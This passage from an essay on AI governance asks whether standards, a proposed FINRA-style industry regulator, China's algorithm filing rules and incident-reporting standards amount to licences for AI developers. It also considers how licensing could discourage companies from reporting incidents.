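The clearest test of whether something is a standard or a licence is what happens if the authority does nothing. A developer can release its model without hearing from NIST, an auditor or the California emergency office, but where a licence is required, it must wait for the licensor's approval. By that test, the October practices, the Accord and even a harmonised European standard are not licences, however much pressure they create. Insurance, contracts and the fear of lawsuits may make a standard expensive to ignore, but a company with an unusual product can still choose another method and defend it.

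The distinction is less clear where a company must satisfy one particular body to stay in business. In 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed that the industry have its own regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and it can expel them, so membership works much like a licence even though people often describe FINRA as self-regulation. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that FINRA depends on nearly a century of securities law and on supervision by a government agency, neither of which exists for AI.

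A filing requirement can turn into an approval requirement, as it has in China. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. The rules call this a filing, but in practice officials examine the service, and companies generally wait for them to accept the filing before a public launch.

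A standard for reporting incidents is much less like a licence than a standard for testing or containing models is. A containment standard sets a pass mark, which a legislature could make a condition of a licence in one sentence. A reporting form only requires a company to enter details such as the date, the model version and the number of people hurt, so the company complies however bad the incident was. ISO's draft reporting standard could therefore serve a voluntary archive, the EU's mandatory system or a future licensing authority without any change to its fields.

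Licensing could discourage reporting if the authority counted each report against the company. The developer that looked least hard for its own failures would then appear safest. A licensing law could counter this by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself, and by making a working system for detecting and reporting failures a condition of the licence.
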